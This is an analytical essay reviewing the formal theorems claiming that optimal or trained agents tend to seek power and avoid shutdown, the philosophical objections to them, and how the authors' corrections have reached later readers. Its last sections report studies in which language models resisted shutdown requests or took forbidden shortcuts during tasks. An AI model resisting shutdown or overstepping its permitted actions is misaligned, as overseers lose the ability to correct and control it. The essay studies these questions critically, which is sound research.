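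The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And even if many agents pursue power, most may stop well short of taking over the world. The argument therefore needs a third claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue something so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

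Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, developed three objections to the 2021 theorems. He calls the first premise shifting. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly as an answer to people who say we could just switch off an AI that was trying to take over. Avoiding shutdown doesn't give the AI a reason to try to take over. The formal definition of power doesn't either, since an agent may want to be in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

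This is logically correct, but it slightly understates the danger of an AI resisting shutdown. An AI with no interest in ruling anybody could still do a lot of damage if it had a faulty goal and wouldn't let people correct it. Resistance to shutdown would make almost any other mistake worse. But the theorems don't establish that an AI would resist shutdown, either.

Thorstad supports the objection with *Instrumental divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow asked which means would be useful to many agents, assuming very little about what they want. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only a few: keeping options open, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. The first is close to what Turner and his co-authors proved, so Gallow's work partly confirms theirs. But Gallow argues that wanting to keep options open doesn't lead an agent to take power from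 people. Disempowering them might even close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Wanting to keep options open is also different from wanting to make it as certain as possible that they stay open.

The point about fewer agents is a stronger argument against killing people than against controlling them, because a dictator still has plenty of people to interact with. The more important lesson, which Thorstad sums up as "nothing from nothing", is that weak assumptions about goals lead to weak conclusions.

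#### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the danger in the theorems would be easy to remove. He starts with a small map from the 2021 paper, in which the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Each room has three states, and shutdown has one. The theorem implies that, for most reward functions, going right is optimal at least as often as going left, and going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down.

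The shutdown state can be replaced with a place called Dreamland, where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. By the same theorem, entering Dreamland is now optimal at least as often as entering either room for most reward functions. Dreamland can consist entirely of harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep.

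Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two replies, each with a drawback. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that these states are much the same and treat them as it would treat shutdown. But then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

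Turner's answer about the five googolplex deaths amounts to the first reply. If an agent's reward function could give each Dreamland state a different reward, most permutations of that function would send the agent there. This is true of permutations, but no sensible engineer would rely on it. A robot rewarded for every cup of coffee will stay out of Dreamland, however large it is, because there is no coffee there.

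Turner's work on features offers a better version of the second reply. If reward functions depend on features and every Dreamland state has the same features, then Dreamland counts as a single outcome, just like shutdown. We then count only the things that goals might depend on. This answers the Dreamland objection to the counting argument, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals before counting, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad and Gallow were asking for.

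Dreamland therefore weakens the theorems more than it weakens the worry behind them, because the coffee robot avoids shutdown on account of its goal, and adding sheep to the map doesn't change that goal.

#### Permutations and actual agents

The last of the three objections is the most important. Thorstad calls permutations "motivationally inert", meaning that we can infer little about what an agent will do with the values it has from what it would do if those values were rearranged.

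He gives a numerical example on the same map. An agent assigns these values to the eight states:

| | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

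For a fully patient agent, shutdown is the only best choice in about 19% of all arrangements of these eight numbers and ties for best in another 9%. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best in most arrangements, but an agent with the values in the first row still shuts down.

Thorstad disputes the objection that this agent was lucky because a slightly different design or different training might have given it one of the other arrangements, most of which would have led it to avoid shutdown. He imagines an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he couldn't easily have turned out that way, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more arrangements, most of which would make him commit a crime, but hardly makes him more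 likely to be a criminal.

The swap fails Turner's later condition because it turns a plausible set of values into an implausible one, so the guarantee about plausible reward functions no longer applies. Turner and Thorstad both think that the raw permutation count is not a forecast, and that one needs to know which goals are realistic. They disagree about what the realistic goals are like. When he wrote about the condition, Turner expected it to hold in many cases, while Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with imperfect training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

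Neither of them proved his side. The old lady is a persuasive example because we know a lot about how people acquire their values, and very little of it resembles shuffling numbers. We can't infer from this that an AI's values will be as reliable. Thorstad relies partly on existing language models' moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. That is decent evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weaker evidence of what it would do as an agent with a long task and a conflicting goal.

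In a 2024 paper, Thorstad complains that the models depict AI as clever enough to overpower humanity, yet give it a mind as simple as those in basic reinforcement learning. A related complaint is that the models describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

These complaints are less convincing against the 2021 theorems. An MDP describes what an agent can bring about and how good each result is, but not how the agent thinks. A mind of any complexity could follow an optimal policy. The count also includes reward functions that penalise harm to people, and an agent that optimises one of them will avoid that harm. But the count gives such a reward function no more weight than a version of it in which harming people earns the highest reward.

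Thorstad's complaint about designers is correct. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an AI, so they describe a world in which nobody exercises any judgment. They show that designers need some judgment, but not whether designers will have enough. The best way to defend the worry about power is to argue from particular goals that people are likely to give an AI, as the authors did with coffee, vaccines and clean rooms. This argument can succeed even if every objection to the counting is correct, but it has to be made separately for each kind of goal.

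## Do the results say anything about trained agents?

The 2021 theorems describe agents that choose perfectly, and no practical training method is guaranteed to produce such an agent. Researchers have tried twice to bring the results closer to real systems. Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement of perfect choice. Two researchers at the AI company DeepMind later kept that requirement but asked which goals an agent might have learned in training.

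### Agents that choose badly

Until the summer of 2021, Turner thought the argument for power-seeking depended on agents choosing optimally. Then he noticed that the proofs use only two facts: an agent with more power can bring about more outcomes, and there are more ways to choose from a large set of outcomes than from a small one. Neither fact requires the agent to choose well. He first explained this in a blog post about *satisficers*, agents that accept any option that is good enough, and then developed it with Tadepalli in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

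*Retargetability* is the property that replaces optimality. Suppose a decision procedure has an adjustable setting θ, such as a reward function, and let p(X | θ) be the chance that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X. In Pac-Man, let A contain one outcome, immediate death, and let B contain two, surviving to eat a cherry and surviving to eat an apple. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes A more likely than B can be rearranged to make B more likely than A. It is *n-retargetable* if each setting that favours A has n such rearrangements, all of them stay within the range of settings under consideration, and no two of them produce the same setting.

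The main theorem is that if a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

number of settings with p(B | θ) > p(A | θ) ≥ n × number of settings with p(B | θ) < p(A | θ).

The proof is a short counting argument. Each setting that favours A yields n settings that favour B, and the conditions ensure that none of these is counted twice.

A small example shows how this works for an agent that isn't optimal. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six arrangements. The agent twice thinks of an outcome at random, possibly the same one both times, and chooses the better of the two. If death is worth 10, the agent chooses it whenever it thinks of it, which has probability 5/9. If death is worth 5, the agent chooses it when it thinks of death but not of the outcome worth 10, which has probability 3/9. If death is worth 0, the agent chooses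 it only when it thinks of death both times, which has probability 1/9.

Survival is therefore more likely in four of the six arrangements. In the other two, death is worth 10. Swapping its value with that of the cherry or the apple produces four different arrangements that favour survival, so the agent is 2-retargetable.

The table compares this agent with four others. Each entry is the chance of survival.

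| Decision procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Usually take the best, with occasional errors | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Think of two, take the better | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Pick at random among all three | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The second procedure is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to the outcome's value (at a "temperature" of 1). The fourth is a satisficer. The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives the same satisficer as an example and states that two-thirds of the arrangements favour survival, but only a third do and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because no arrangement favours death.

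Every row averages two-thirds because none of these procedures depends on which outcome is death. Over all the arrangements, each outcome comes up a third of the time, and two of the three outcomes involve survival. Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this for every procedure that depends only on how good each option is expected to be, including always picking the worst outcome, as long as the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one.

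The theorem is so general because it excludes only procedures with a built-in leaning. This generality also makes it less informative than it sounds, since an agent that picks an outcome at random "tends to seek power" in this sense as much as a perfect planner does. Turner's example of a useful leaning was imitation learning, in which a system copies human behaviour. If it copies a cautious person, changing a utility function does not affect what it does.

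But picking outcomes at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. In Pac-Man, an agent that moves at random soon runs into a ghost, while one that picks a final screen at random, and is able to reach it, usually has to survive for a while first. So the agent still needs some competence at reaching outcomes, though not at choosing them.

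### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli explored this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game was hard for AI for many years because the player has to do a lot before earning any points.

Turner and Tadepalli started with the player's first move. There are five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If an agent picks the move with the highest reward, it climbs down in only a fifth of the ways to assign five different rewards to the moves. If every other move kills the player, the agent therefore tends to die. If the reward instead depends on where the player ends up, the agent tends to survive, because survival leads to more places. So the theorem can support opposite predictions about the same move, depending on whether the rewards are assigned to moves or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli considered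 retargetability over moves less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

Next they considered what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room than if he stays. Suppose there are 500 times as many, and a perfect planner is rewarded according to the final screen. Then at least 500 times as many ways of assigning the rewards to the screens lead the planner to leave the room as lead it to stay.

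Nobody can run a perfect planner on Montezuma's Revenge, so "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" turns to reinforcement learning and uses a more realistic reward. The agent gets a fixed number of points for each item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) it holds at the end. Permuting the reward function now means swapping the point values between items.

DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. It isn't retargetable away from that room, because rewards outside the room can't affect an agent that never reaches them.

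Turner and Tadepalli then imagined a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. In the first room the agent can get a key, and in the others it can also get a sword. They assumed that the items are all worth different, positive amounts, and that the agent will fetch the sword if it is worth more than the key. So if the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more. Swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable.

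The argument assumes that training produces an agent that fetches the sword when the sword is worth more. A perfect agent would always leave the first room, since it could finish with both a key and a sword. The argument also requires the items to have positive values. As with the StarCraft player, if every item lost the agent points, no swap would lead it to collect any.

The argument then becomes openly speculative. Turner and Tadepalli expected Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, to be even more retargetable. They suggested that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them at many different outcomes, and concluded that once reinforcement learning is good enough, trained agents "will tend to seek power in the real world". They also wrote that their results don't prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world.

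The general idea is plausible, because a training method that works for only one task isn't very useful. But, as with the 2021 theorems, counting permutations doesn't show which reward functions people will choose.

Turner suggested testing part of the theory by rewarding agents for reaching different regions of a Minecraft world and seeing what they learn. Weak agents would wander near the start whatever the reward. Most of the regions that more capable agents could reach would be far away, so most rewards should teach them to tame a horse early and head for the Nether, a part of the game where traveling one block counts as traveling eight in the main world.

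When Turner presented the paper on his website, he recommended it over the 2021 paper for communicating the concern. But whenever he imagined posting it, he felt that sharing the result would "just make it worse", because he had come to see the usual worries about utility maximisation as subtly misguided. A more general theorem could easily give that way of thinking more authority.

### Goals that fit the training

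A more direct approach is to ask which goals an agent could have after training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accepted two of Turner's criticisms, that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward and that training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible reward functions. They then asked what follows if the agent at least learns a goal that fits its training.

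"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" calls a reward function *training-compatible* if the trained agent takes the best action according to that function in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end of the level" are both training-compatible. When other researchers moved the coin after training, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

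Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that a reward function can represent this goal, and that every reward function compatible with its training is equally likely. They then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. From there, it cannot reach any state it visited in training, so its training does not directly limit the rewards that its goal assigns to the states ahead.

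Shutdown gives the agent a reward once, after which nothing more happens. The alternative is a *recurrent* state, one that the agent can be sure of returning to again and again. What matters is V, the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the agent can walk down a corridor to a room and stay there for ever. It arrives on the second step, so

V = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ).

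At γ = 0.9, V is 9. If shutdown is worth 10, the room 1 and the corridor 0, shutting down yields 10 and going to the room yields 9 (leaving out a factor of γ common to both), so the agent shuts down. With the shutdown and room rewards swapped, shutting down yields 1 and going to the room yields 90, so the agent goes to the room. Both versions of the goal fit the training equally well, because they differ only in states the agent has never seen.

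The same swap works for every recurrent state with a V above 1. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, and the retargetability theorem implies that the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, which is 90% when n = 9.

However, the result depends less on the counting than it seems to. At γ = 0.95, V rises to 19, so the agent prefers the room to shutdown, which is worth 10, without any swap. As γ approaches 1, the agent avoids shutdown under any goal that gives even a small positive reward to a recurrent state, because shutdown gives its reward only once. In the 2021 theorems, by contrast, an agent that shuts down stays in that state and collects its reward forever, just as it does with candy.

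The difference matters for goals about the world rather than the agent. If a robot's goal is a quiet house, the house will stay quiet after somebody switches the robot off, but in this model that quiet counts for only a single step.

The result also depends on no reward being negative. If shutdown is worth −3, the room is worth −1 and V is 9, the agent receives −3 in total for shutting down and −9 for staying in the room, so it shuts down. After the swap, it receives −1 for shutting down and −27 for staying, so it still shuts down. An agent that loses points for every hour it spends on a task may have a goal like this.

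The claim that rearranging the new rewards does not affect training also seems to have a gap. The stated assumptions rule out a path from the new states to the old ones, but they allow a path from the old states to the new ones. If the agent could have reached the new states during training, a very large reward there might have made it better to leave the training area.

Krakovna and Kramar present most of these conditions as simplifications and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold. Their theorem doesn't imply that such situations are common, or that an agent would harm anyone to stay switched on.

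### The argument in the comments

Turner objected strongly when Krakovna and Kramar posted their result on the Alignment Forum. He thought its assumptions wouldn't hold for the trained networks he cared about, such as language models, and that this limitation was more serious than they seemed to think. He also disliked the phrase "goal set", since it again treats reward functions as goals.

Krakovna agreed that the random draw was a strong assumption that might fail, but replied that the result was about standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant to apply to language models. Turner couldn't see which assumption excluded language models. He later accepted that they didn't fit the theorem, after somebody pointed out that people usually fine-tune them with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

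Turner's best evidence came from an experiment with a network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to head for the top right and to seek cheese more strongly once there. He had predicted roughly this before seeing the results.

A goal drawn at random from the training-compatible set would almost never lead to this behaviour. One goal in the set is to reach the cheese in the training mazes and the bottom left square everywhere else, and countless others are just as arbitrary. Turner admitted that he had predicted the result informally, but thought it "better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong". Krakovna answered that informal reasoning makes it hard to tell whether you are right.

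She also argued that the experiment missed the point. In her view, the training-compatible set can't predict what an agent will do in general, but it may still predict that the agent will avoid shutdown, because so many different goals lead it to do so. Turner conceded that power-seeking follows from the assumptions, but objected that they are improbable, so the theorem doesn't show that power-seeking is probable. He still expected agents with goals to show instrumental convergence, but thought that Krakovna and Kramar had given no valid argument for it.

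Turner is right about the random draw, and the maze is good evidence against it. But Krakovna's reply is stronger than it looks, because a sufficiently patient agent in this model would avoid shutdown under almost any goal, however training selected it. A mouse that values cheese and the top right corner would gain nothing from being switched off. Neither of them raised the more important objection, which is to the way the model treats shutdown.

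In the same exchange, Turner wrote that he "sometimes fantasize[d] about retracting one or both papers", though he has not retracted either. This is his strongest public statement against the papers, and it covers the sequel, which he recommends elsewhere.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also rejects the random draw. He gives the example of someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended. They will probably not steal it, even if they have never seen an albino snake, because they have learned about theft in general. A random draw implies that an AI would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. Thorstad argues that trained systems recognise the relevant features of a new situation, so they may similarly learn that they should honour requests to shut down. He adds that it isn't clear what "equally likely" means when there are infinitely many reward functions.

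As a rough estimate, if training makes each goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of its n counterparts, the guaranteed minimum chance of avoiding shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + w). With nine rooms (n = 9) and w = 81, it falls from 90% to 10%.

But an agent that learns features of its training may learn the wrong ones. The CoinRun agent learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests. That worry is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on assuming a random draw.

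### Three different claims

People who cite these results for trained agents often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What bears on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A training procedure could be aimed at many goals | The retargetability theorem takes this as a premise, and the Montezuma's Revenge argument supports it for algorithms that explore well | Tests of the procedures that developers use |
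| Training tends to yield power-seeking goals | The theorem of Krakovna and Kramar, if one accepts its assumptions | Evidence about which goals training favours |
| This trained system seeks power | Neither theorem | Observation of the system |

A taxi can go to any address in a city, and most addresses are outside the centre. That doesn't tell us whether most passengers want to leave the centre, let alone where tonight's passenger is going.

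Several groups have recently studied power-seeking in language models without using any of the theorems. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Asking them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Rates were much lower when the work was more ordinary. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models a total of 2,800 system administration tasks and estimated that they sought power in 0% to 5.6% of them, depending on the model. Part of the highest figure came from a model that invented instructions for itself. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style tasks that offered a shortcut, usually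 a forbidden one. The models took it in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and the rate rose from 2% to 18% when the permitted route was blocked. The paper cautions that this doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests in which seven models received a shutdown request during a programming or other computer task and could check that it was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in three settings, and the worst result for a single model was 11.7%. Some said that they wanted to finish their work, while others doubted the request. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points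 that way but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small.

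## Have the corrections reached readers of the original claim?

Researchers can now look for power-seeking directly in trained systems, but people still cite the 2021 theorems. Whether those people come across a correction depends a lot on where they look.

### Where the claim and the corrections are

Turner added his warnings piecemeal. He and his co-authors revised the preprint in January 2023, and in May he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He put a similar warning on a companion post, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, whose bolder title omits "often" and "in MDPs". There he added that the post confuses "utility" with "reward".

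| Place | What a reader sees |
|---|---|
| Conference page for *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | The 2021 abstract, with no correction and no link to the revised preprint |
| Preprint record | A slightly reworded abstract, the dates of ten versions, and a comment that optimal policies can differ greatly from learned ones |
| Revised preprint | The same theorems, with a footnote on when reward functions describe an agent's goals |
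| Conference page for the sequel by Turner and Tadepalli | An abstract that warns that trained agents need not be close to optimal |
| The two forum posts | A warning at the top, before the argument starts |
| Turner's website | A warning against treating reward functions as goals, and advice to prefer the sequel |

Scholars cite the conference version, whose page has no warning. The preprint includes a warning that optimal policies and reward functions may be poor descriptions of trained agents. Turner gives his harshest assessment, that his original post is practically irrelevant to alignment, only in his blog posts. Readers of those posts probably need the warning least, since Turner published his argument about reward to much the same audience.

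The 2021 paper has no mathematical error for the conference to correct. The conference's archive does contain one of the authors' clearest warnings, in the abstract of the sequel, but readers of the 2021 page have to know that the sequel exists to find it.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* says in its introduction that its authors expect future work to translate their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Readers who later find the sequel, or the theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, could easily assume that it completes this work.

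### How one critic came to cite the theorems

Eight texts, found by searching for works that cite or explain the 2021 paper, give some evidence of how writers have handled the original claim and its corrections. They include research papers, a philosophy paper, an encyclopedia entry and two explainers, but no policy reports. One text dates from 2022 and serves as a baseline. Eight texts found this way can show how a correction reaches readers or fails to reach them, but not how often either happens.

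The most surprising of these readers is Richard Ngo. He had told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, but he later cited the theorems in successive versions of the same work.

Richard Ngo first published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* as a forum report in August 2022. The report distinguishes an AI system's goals from the reward function used to train it, which is the core of Turner's argument about reward. It also says that Turner and his co-authors "formalize the intuitive claim" that power is useful for many goals, but its discussion of the theorems doesn't mention optimal policies. Ngo concluded that superhuman systems would probably find ways to gain power, partly by disempowering humans, even if nobody could predict their goals.

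Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined him for the paper version, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). The paper calls the theorems "one way of formalizing" Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and states that the result is about optimal policies. This description is modest and accurate. But just before it, the paper lists acquiring resources, influencing other agents and preserving one's goals as examples of useful subgoals. Just after it, the paper describes each of these as a way to increase power in the theorems' sense, although the theorems don't model any of them.

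They then offer a second reading of Bostrom's thesis, in which systems that plan ahead have an "inductive bias" towards power. An inductive bias is a tendency in what a system learns or how it generalises. The theorems don't model learning, so they can't show that systems have such a bias.

The final conference version, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), is better in some ways. They now mention that the theorems' reward functions are random. They also concede something close to LeCun's 2019 point that a robot sent to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched it. They are concerned with goals that apply over long periods and in many situations.

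They also added evidence about trained systems. In one study, language models fine-tuned to score highly in text-based social games took the most power-seeking actions. In another, larger models and those with more reinforcement learning expressed a stronger desire to gain resources and keep their goals. Expressing a desire is different from acting on it, but both studies at least observed the kind of system the paper is about.

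But their description of the theorems became bolder, changing from "one way of formalizing" the thesis to "a formal statement" of it. They also wrote that optimal policies tend to move to states with high power. Turner had rejected this as a general rule in December 2019 because of the school-leaver example. None of the three versions mentions the symmetry that the theorems require.

In the next sentence of the 2024 paper, Ngo and colleagues write that the results extend to some policies that aren't optimal, citing Turner and Tadepalli, and to agents that learn goals, citing Krakovna and Kramar. The claim about learned goals is too simple. Krakovna and Kramar assume that every goal compatible with the training is equally likely, whereas Ngo and colleagues suggest earlier that training may favour goals that are simpler to represent. Their working example is also a large pretrained model fine-tuned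 with human feedback, and Krakovna had told Turner that her result wasn't meant to apply to language models.

Ngo had explained the gap between optimal policies and trained agents to Turner, so he can't have overlooked it. The most likely explanation is that he didn't think his argument depended on closing it. He and his co-authors argue separately that AI systems will develop goals and plan towards them, and they use the theorems to support the claim that power is useful for many goals. This is close to the only use Turner still defends, which applies the theorems to the goals inside an agent rather than to the reward function that trained it.

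This is a reasonable way to use the result, but readers have to work it out for themselves. The conference version uses the word "prove" and lists extensions, but it contains no sign that the theorems' lead author had become one of their critics.

Older versions also stay in use. The readings for a University of Utah course include the version that Ngo and colleagues posted on 1 September 2023, so students don't automatically see later changes.

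### The caveat that a reader offered to write

In July 2023 a forum reader challenged how an online explainer by Jannes Elstner described the theorems. The reader argued that they are about picking an agent at random from a large collection, and that they don't clearly apply to any single agent.

The reader's example was a game that can last up to a million steps. At each step the agent can stop or carry on, and each possible reward function gives a reward only if the agent stops at one particular step. At the first step, carrying on is optimal for 999,999 of the million reward functions. But a designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can choose the reward function that rewards stopping there. The majority makes no difference, because the designer doesn't choose the reward function at random.

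The reader's second example doesn't need a designer. A room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them. Nobody would expect an agent to prefer the room with extra atoms for that reason, even though more reward functions would favour it.

Elstner accepted the main point as it applied to Turner's own theorems, and noted that the sequel isn't about trained agents. Elstner argued that the adjustable setting in the sequel belongs to the training procedure, not to the agent. Elstner thought Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gave better support, because it needs only some situations that the agent never met in training. For a system that works from images, new images would be enough, and no training set contains every possible image.

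The reader agreed that this was an improvement but saw two problems. One was that the result depends on how many ways there are to shut down compared with ways to carry on, which is much like Thorstad's later point about Dreamland. The other was that the theorem fails if training favours some compatible goals over others. This second objection is slightly overstated, since only a strong preference makes the guarantee useless.

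For the second problem, the reader relied on Turner's own comments about the Krakovna and Kramar paper, which Elstner had brought up. So a correction had reached both the reader and Elstner, and they agreed on most of what it implied.

The explainer's readers still had to be told. Elstner invited the reader who had complained to leave suggestions in the shared document behind the article. That reader, who wasn't responsible for the page, offered to try to add a short caveat. The thread doesn't record whether the caveat ever went in. If it didn't, the correction stayed in a comment thread that most of the explainer's readers would have had no reason to open.

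### Repeating the warning and keeping the conclusion

Krakovna and Kramar are the clearest case of people who saw a correction and still found the theorems useful. They open their introduction by claiming that most reward functions give reinforcement learning agents an incentive to seek power, leaving out the word "optimal". In the next sentence, they cite Turner's 2022 argument that a trained agent may not learn to pursue its training reward. They treated the correction as a list of gaps to fill, and they try to fill some of them in the rest of the paper.

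"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" appeared in April 2023, a month before Turner edited the blog post. Krakovna and Kramar, who wrote it, could not have known how strongly he would criticize the theorems, and his harshest remarks came partly in reply to them. Their assumptions are open to doubt, and Turner doubted them, but they told readers what the problem was and why they thought they could avoid it.

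Later writers had more warning. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026), which treats human override as a cost to an AI system whatever its goal, reports the 2021 result with unusual care. It mentions the symmetries and notes that the theorem covers most reward functions, not all. It also applies Turner's argument about reward to its own evidence, as a general caution, and leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

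But according to the same passage, power-seeking is no longer a hypothesis about future superintelligence, because it is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. The settings listed are optimal policies, learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and small grid worlds. The claim is defensible for each setting, but none of them settles the hypothesis, which is about a very different kind of system. Citing an experiment alongside a proof about one idealised agent doesn't make the proof evidence about another kind of agent.

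*The Veto Variable* also describes Krakovna and Kramar as replacing the assumption of optimality with one about training-compatible goals. Their theorem still assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, so a reader who believes they dropped this assumption will think the theorem is closer to real systems than it is.

The explainer page *Power-Seeking* similarly repeats the comment on the preprint almost word for word. It says that optimal policies "can be qualitatively divorced" from what training produces, credits this point to Turner and his co-authors, and adds that the symmetries don't exist in every environment. It also warns that the work doesn't prove that any given trained system will seek power. This is an excellent account of the work's limits for a short introduction.

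The caveats have little effect on the rest of the page. The page begins with the claim that sufficiently capable optimisers tend to seek power regardless of what people told them to do. After the caveats, it describes power-seeking as a "default pressure" that optimisation keeps bringing back. A theorem that compares optimal policies describes no such pressure, since nothing in it pushes an agent from one policy to another.

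*Power-Seeking* does have a separate argument for such a pressure. Resources usually help with the assigned task, so training will often reward an agent for getting them. This argument would be equally plausible without the theorems, and it fits Turner's account of reward as something that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. But because the page presents the formal result first, readers are likely to think the mathematics supports the argument about training too.

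Longterm Wiki does better simply by copying the revised preprint's footnote about reward, so its readers get a correction that the conference page lacks.

### What a missing correction can mean

The table compares how the eight texts discuss the theorems. Citing the sequel doesn't count as mentioning a correction, since a writer may cite it just as a further result.

| Text | Does it state that the theorems concern optimal policies? | Does it mention a correction by the authors? | What does it use the theorems for? |
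|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues, 2022 version | Yes | No | To formalise Bostrom's thesis |
| Krakovna and Kramar, 2023 | Indirectly | Yes, on reward | As the basis for a new theorem |
| Thread on Elstner's explainer, 2023 | In passing | Yes, Turner's comments on the new theorem | To settle what an explainer should claim |
| Ngo and colleagues, 2024 version | Yes | No | To support a case for AI risk |
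| Longterm Wiki | Yes | Yes, the footnote on reward | As a reference entry |
| *Power-Seeking* | Yes | Yes, on learned policies | To explain a "default pressure" |
| Thorstad, 2026 | Yes | No | As a target for criticism |
| *The Veto Variable*, 2026 | Yes | Yes, on reward | As formal evidence of power-seeking |

Retellings of the result have kept the word "optimal" more often than one might expect from the early ones. The five texts that mention a correction mostly mention the milder ones, which concern the difference between optimal and learned policies or between rewards and goals. Someone who relied on these texts would know that the theorems have limits, but probably not that Turner has fantasised about retracting them.

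The three texts that don't mention a correction have different explanations. The 2022 version by Ngo and his co-authors appeared after Turner's argument about reward but before the revised preprint. By 2024 most of the warnings were public, and Ngo had long understood the main problem, so his omission was a judgment about what to include.

It is less clear whether the corrections reached Thorstad. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), he cites the 2021 paper and the sequel but none of Turner's later posts. He can't have left them out just because they were informal, since his bibliography includes an Alignment Forum report and one of his own blog posts. He also lists a 2020 work by "Turner and Schneider" among the papers that build on the 2021 theorems. According to his bibliography, this is a chapter about merging with AI by Cody Turner, a different person. The mistake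 is weak evidence that he hadn't followed Alexander Turner's work closely.

He also lists the 2021 paper among academic defences of the concern that AI threatens humanity's survival, and cites it as a source for the argument that power-seeking AI would disempower everyone. The paper contains loose remarks that suggest this, and Thorstad quotes some of them. But the authors state in the introduction that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

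The corrections wouldn't have changed the mathematics that Thorstad criticises, and he was entitled to criticise a paper that people still cite. But Turner, the lead author, had already published his own doubts about counting permutations, so Thorstad could have supported his strongest objection by quoting him. Instead, Thorstad worked out much of that objection again and presented it as a reply to Turner.

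## How do corrections by authors fare in other sciences?

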